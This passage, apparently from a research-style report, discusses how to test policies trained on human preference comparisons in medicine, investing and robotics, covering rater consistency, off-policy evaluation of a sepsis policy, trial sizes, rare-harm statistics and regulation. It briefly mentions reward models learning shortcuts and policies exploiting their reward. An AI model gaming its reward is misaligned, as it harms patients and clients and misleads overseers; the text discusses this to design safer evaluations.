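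The prompt told the model to choose what a typical client in the manager's region would want, so the answers reflect the model's picture of each region. Small changes in wording changed the European manager's weights considerably. The weights also did not reliably predict results. The Texan manager's answers gave the Sharpe ratio a weight of 0.38, and the European's gave it 0.13. On later market data, however, the Texan's portfolios fell 0.061 below the Sharpe ratio of a policy that optimized only that ratio, while the European's fell 0.023 below it, though both figures varied widely between runs.

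*Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) describes another system that chooses investments according to preferences, but the researchers derived those preferences from eight standard investment mandates and historical data. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) mentions, without naming an example, that others have applied methods inspired by human feedback to recommending portfolios. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a trading or advice system on real investors' comparisons.

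Investment firms may already have suitable data. Alsabah and colleagues mention a study of a real platform on which investors could accept the program's portfolio or override it. A firm could treat each override as a comparison, much as Singh and colleagues propose for doctors. It would still have to find out whether the client disliked the risk, disagreed with the forecast or needed the money for something else.

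## What a study with real patients, clinicians or investors would have to show

An investment firm that trained a program on its clients' overrides would still have to show that the clients ended up better off. Preference learning can "work" in four senses, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People answer consistently | Repeat some of the questions | A tired doctor picks whichever option is on the left |
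| They would still endorse their answers later | Ask again once the results are known | A patient likes a stimulator setting for an afternoon but not for a month |
| The trained policy improves outcomes | Run a controlled trial against other ways of setting the goal | The reward model predicts the answers but has learned a shortcut |
| It does so without rare serious harm | Monitor thousands of cases | The policy gives one patient in 1,000 a dangerous dose |

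The raters who taught a program to play Pong would have passed the first test because they consistently favoured hitting the ball, but the program they trained would have failed the third test.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a doctor gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, independently. If she sees the same question twice, her answers match with probability

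$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

A participant who errs on one in ten answers will answer a repeated question the same way 82% of the time. If she errs on one in four, that falls to 62.5%. Fifty repeated questions are enough for a rough estimate of her error rate. If 41 of the 50 pairs of answers match, the rate is probably between 4% and 17%.

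Repeat questions should come days later, so that the participant doesn't just remember her answer, and the two options should swap sides. Someone who always picks the left-hand option will agree with herself every time if the sides stay the same, but never if they swap. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list this habit in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, among several already known to survey researchers. People also tend to favour the first or last option they see, and their answers can get worse as they tire.

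Several of their practical points would matter in a hospital:

- **Order.** A mediocre treatment may look good straight after a disastrous one. Shuffling the questions differently for each rater stops this effect, and tiredness, from always falling on the same comparisons.
- **Instructions.** Guidelines generally improve the answers, but the examples in them can also steer people. Raters who can ask questions, in person or by chat, are less likely to misunderstand the task.
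- **Pay.** Several studies found no gain in quality from performance bonuses, and higher wages seem to produce more answers but not better ones.
- **Interface.** In one robot experiment, raters couldn't judge depth in a flat video, so the learned reward missed the intended behaviour. A treatment chart that leaves out kidney function could cause the same kind of failure.

Crowdsourcing companies often screen raters with questions that have known answers. This is risky in a preference study, because a "wrong" answer may be an honest difference of opinion. The study should screen only with questions that any competent rater would answer the same way, such as whether the patient in a record died.

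Kaufmann and colleagues note that many papers don't say who gave the feedback, and that the studies they surveyed generally used fewer than 20 raters. They cite Ziegler and colleagues' language experiments, in which the researchers agreed with their hired raters on only 38% of judgements about sentiment and 46% about summaries. The researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of a small subset. A hospital study should therefore measure how often specialists agree among themselves before treating other raters' disagreement with them as error.

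### Asking again when the results are in

A patient can give the same answer on Monday and Friday and still regret her choice six months later. To test for this, researchers could repeat the original questions after a few days and again after six months. If her answers match the originals 82% of the time in the first repeat but only 65% in the second, careless errors don't explain the extra disagreement.

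A change in a patient's stated preferences might not be a mistake. In comments to the European Medicines Agency on a draft international guideline for patient preference studies, the Acute Leukemia Advocates Network objected that the draft treats preferences as fairly static, although patients' priorities can shift dramatically as a disease progresses. A system for long-term treatment would therefore have to ask patients about their preferences repeatedly.

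A doctor who learns that the patient died may, in hindsight, reject a decision that was right on the evidence at the time. The follow-up should therefore ask her separately whether the decision was sound given what was known then and which result she would rather have had. If she still judges the decision sound, the program has learned something about good decisions, even when the outcome was bad.

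A better test is possible for patients with an adjustable device. Each patient could spend one month with the setting she chose and one with the clinic's setting, in random order and without knowing which was which, then say which month she preferred. The natural time to ask investors again is after a large fall in the market.

### Why past records are a poor test of a new policy

Before trying a treatment policy on patients, its designers will want to estimate how well it would have worked for past patients. The estimate is most reliable, but least useful, when the policy does what doctors already do.

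Riachi and colleagues explain the standard method, *importance sampling*. It averages the results of past patients, but gives more weight to those whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The weight of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If the new policy recommends a single treatment at each decision, a stay's weight drops to zero as soon as a doctor does anything else. Suppose a stay in intensive care involves 20 decisions, and doctors make the recommended choice 80% of the time. They follow the policy throughout in only $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$ of stays, so about 230 of 20,000 stays would count. If doctors made the recommended choice half the time, probably none would.

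Designers can instead fit a model that predicts the results of the new policy. Its estimates vary less, but they are biased when the policy leads to situations the records rarely contain. Other methods combine the two approaches but still need enough similar cases. Restricting the policy to treatments doctors have already used in similar situations makes the estimates more trustworthy.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) show what can go wrong with a treatment policy in *Trajectory Inspection*. They rebuilt a well-known sepsis policy from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and looked for recommendations that doctors had hardly ever followed. One kind of patient, with mostly normal readings, appeared 632 times. The doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was just 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no drug to raise blood pressure. The policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of the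 drug, a combination doctors had chosen six times.

They then read the medical notes of one such patient, a woman recovering well from heart surgery. The policy recommended restarting fluids and drugs that her doctors had already reduced or stopped, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs. In some simulated versions of her stay, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the blood pressure drug, although doctors would normally wean a patient off it first. Another patient survived in every simulation but had actually died of respiratory failure, and had advanced lung cancer according to the notes.

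Ji and colleagues also point out that a policy of giving no drugs at all has scored well against current practice in some evaluations. Hidden confounding can produce this result. Suppose 80% of patients are mildly ill and get no drug, and 2% of them die. The other 20% are severely ill and get the drug, and 30% of them die, but 60% would die without it. Overall mortality is 7.6%. An evaluation without data on how ill people were would estimate, from the untreated patients, that giving nobody the drug would lower mortality to 2%, when it would actually raise it to 13.6%.

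A good score on past records shouldn't be enough to put a policy into use. Clinicians can sometimes rule a policy out in a few hours by reading its oddest recommendations, though this catches absurd errors much more easily than subtle ones.

### From simulation to supervised use

A sensible path to real use starts with simulation, where finding policies that exploit the reward takes few resources. Testing on past records and inspection by clinicians come next. The program can then run silently, making recommendations for current patients that the people treating them never see.

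Running the program silently, without acting on its recommendations, shows whether the data arrive in time, how often the program disagrees with doctors, and how often it suggests something no doctor would do. Other clinicians can judge the disagreements without knowing which choice was the program's. But they can't see how the patient would have responded to the program's choice. After the first disagreement, the patient is following the doctor's plan, so the program's later recommendations are for a situation that might never have arisen if its advice had been followed.

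Silent running is more informative in finance because later prices show what an untried portfolio would have earned, at least for a client too small to move the market. But they don't show whether the client would have kept the portfolio or sold it in a panic.

In supervised use, a clinician or adviser sees each recommendation and decides whether to follow it, so the results describe the person and the program together. A prudent study would begin with recommended doses in the normal range and record the reason for every override. If doctors accept 98% of recommendations, their supervision may add little protection. Researchers could check this by including some clearly wrong recommendations in a training simulator.

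### The right comparison

Even if a controlled trial found that patients did better with a preference-trained policy than with usual care, the preferences might have contributed nothing. Shin and colleagues' robots often did as well with a constant reward as with the true one. The trial therefore needs at least three groups: usual care, a policy trained on a hand-written reward, and a policy trained on comparisons. The two policies should use the same records, algorithm and dose limits. A robot trial could add a policy trained on demonstrations that took people as long to give as the comparisons did.

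The researchers must choose the outcome in advance, and it can't be the reward model's score or the raters' approval. Patients can help choose it. The PREFER Consortium's *PREFER Recommendations* describe two main uses of information about patients' preferences, which are helping to choose outcomes and finding out which trade-offs patients accept.

Trials of this kind are large. If 20% of patients die under one policy and 18% under another, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the better policy cut deaths to 15%, about 900 per group would be enough. Exoskeleton studies can be much smaller because each wearer can try both policies.

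If a policy is trained on comparisons made by five doctors, even a trial with 6,000 patients would show only how good that policy is, not how good the method would be with five other doctors. Training several policies on separate groups of doctors, and comparing them at least in simulation, would show how much the choice of doctors matters.

### What "no harm so far" means

If a policy seriously harms a fraction $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

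$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n.$$

| Cases without harm | Rate of harm that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all six patients who received the sepsis policy's unusual recommendation had survived, the true death rate could still have been 39%. A system that has treated 300 people without an accident may still seriously harm one patient in a hundred.

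The cases also have to be independent. The 180 walks in the LineCoSpar study came from six people. If falls depend mainly on the wearer's build or balance, the study has closer to six independent cases than 180, and the limit is nearer 39% than the one in 60 calculated from 180 walks.

Many patients with sepsis die whatever their doctors do, so a study has to test whether the policy causes more harm than usual care. It would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare complication from one in 1,000 patients to two in 1,000. Few trials could be that large, so monitoring has to continue after the system is in general use.

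Updating the policy makes it harder to show that accidents are rare. Suppose a hospital treats 3,000 patients in a year without an accident but retrains the policy every month. Each version has treated only about 250 people, so its accident rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Evidence about earlier versions is still of some use if the changes are small, but someone has to show that they are.

### When the people affected disagree

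Suppose a drug shortens recovery by two days but leaves one patient in ten with lasting numbness, and 60% of patients would take it. A reward model trained on all the patients' answers could recommend it to everyone, including the 40% who would refuse. Asking each patient first avoids this problem, which would remain even if the model were trained on more people's answers.

Sepsis patients are often too ill to answer questions about their preferences. A relative could answer for them, but ACRP (2016), an association of clinical research professionals, had asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2015 to remove a similar option, that of caregivers providing preference information on a patient's behalf. A relative may be wrong about what the patient wants, or may be thinking partly of the burden of care. However, excluding relatives would leave some of the sickest patients with no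 one to speak for them. People who have recovered from sepsis might be a better source for a general policy, although they can't represent those who died.

Patients who can answer could choose among the options that clinicians consider medically acceptable, such as different frequencies for a brain stimulator. Refusing treatment has to be one of the options, even if every clinician would advise against it.

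An insurer's interest in cost is also legitimate, because money spent on one patient isn't available for another. But that interest should appear as a budget that others can see and challenge, not as a hidden influence on clinicians' answers.

Bystanders are entitled not to be hit by a delivery robot, but someone who dislikes robots shouldn't be able to ban them from the corridor. A fixed limit on how close the robot may pass to a person meets both requirements. Whatever rule a study adopts, it should report results separately for each group, because a good average can hide consistently bad results for one group.

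### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, these include human oversight, risk management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

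- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review mentions credit assessment as an example, which is a different activity from investment advice.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The 2026 regulation moved machinery into a group of products that the Act mostly doesn't regulate directly. Machinery law will have to incorporate matching requirements instead, which could affect many robots. The regulation also lets developers of high-risk AI for regulated products test it in real conditions, subject to safeguards and to other laws. The Act exempts prototypes built solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, 2026).

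The new duties generally don't apply to high-risk systems on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether retraining a reward model on new answers would count.

In the United States, the FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) replaced guidance from 2016. It covers evidence of how desirable or acceptable patients find the alternatives, from a device's early design to its use after approval. Companies don't have to submit this evidence, and the guidance isn't binding. The National Health Council (2024), which represents patient organisations and others, had argued that patients' feedback after approval was critical.

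Gebben, a health economist at the FDA, explains in a presentation that a study should describe the options clearly and fairly. The submission should also explain how the participants represent the people who will use the device, and include a statistical analysis plan. Results from healthy volunteers would be weak evidence for claims about paralysed people who wear exoskeletons.

The FDA considered a study of patients' preferences when it approved a weight-loss device in January 2015, although the device had missed the main targets of its clinical trial. The study helped the agency weigh known benefits against known risks, but it wasn't used to train the device. Even good preference evidence wouldn't show that a trained policy was safe.

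For devices that change after approval, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan, reviewed by the agency in advance, in which the manufacturer states what changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, although *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require one.

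An exoskeleton maker might use such a plan to let the device keep learning from its wearer within a fixed range of gaits. The plan could require every new gait to pass a stability test before the wearer tries it, and require the device to return to its old settings if she stumbles more often. If her answers suggested that she preferred a gait outside that range, even strongly, the maker would still need new evidence that it was safe.
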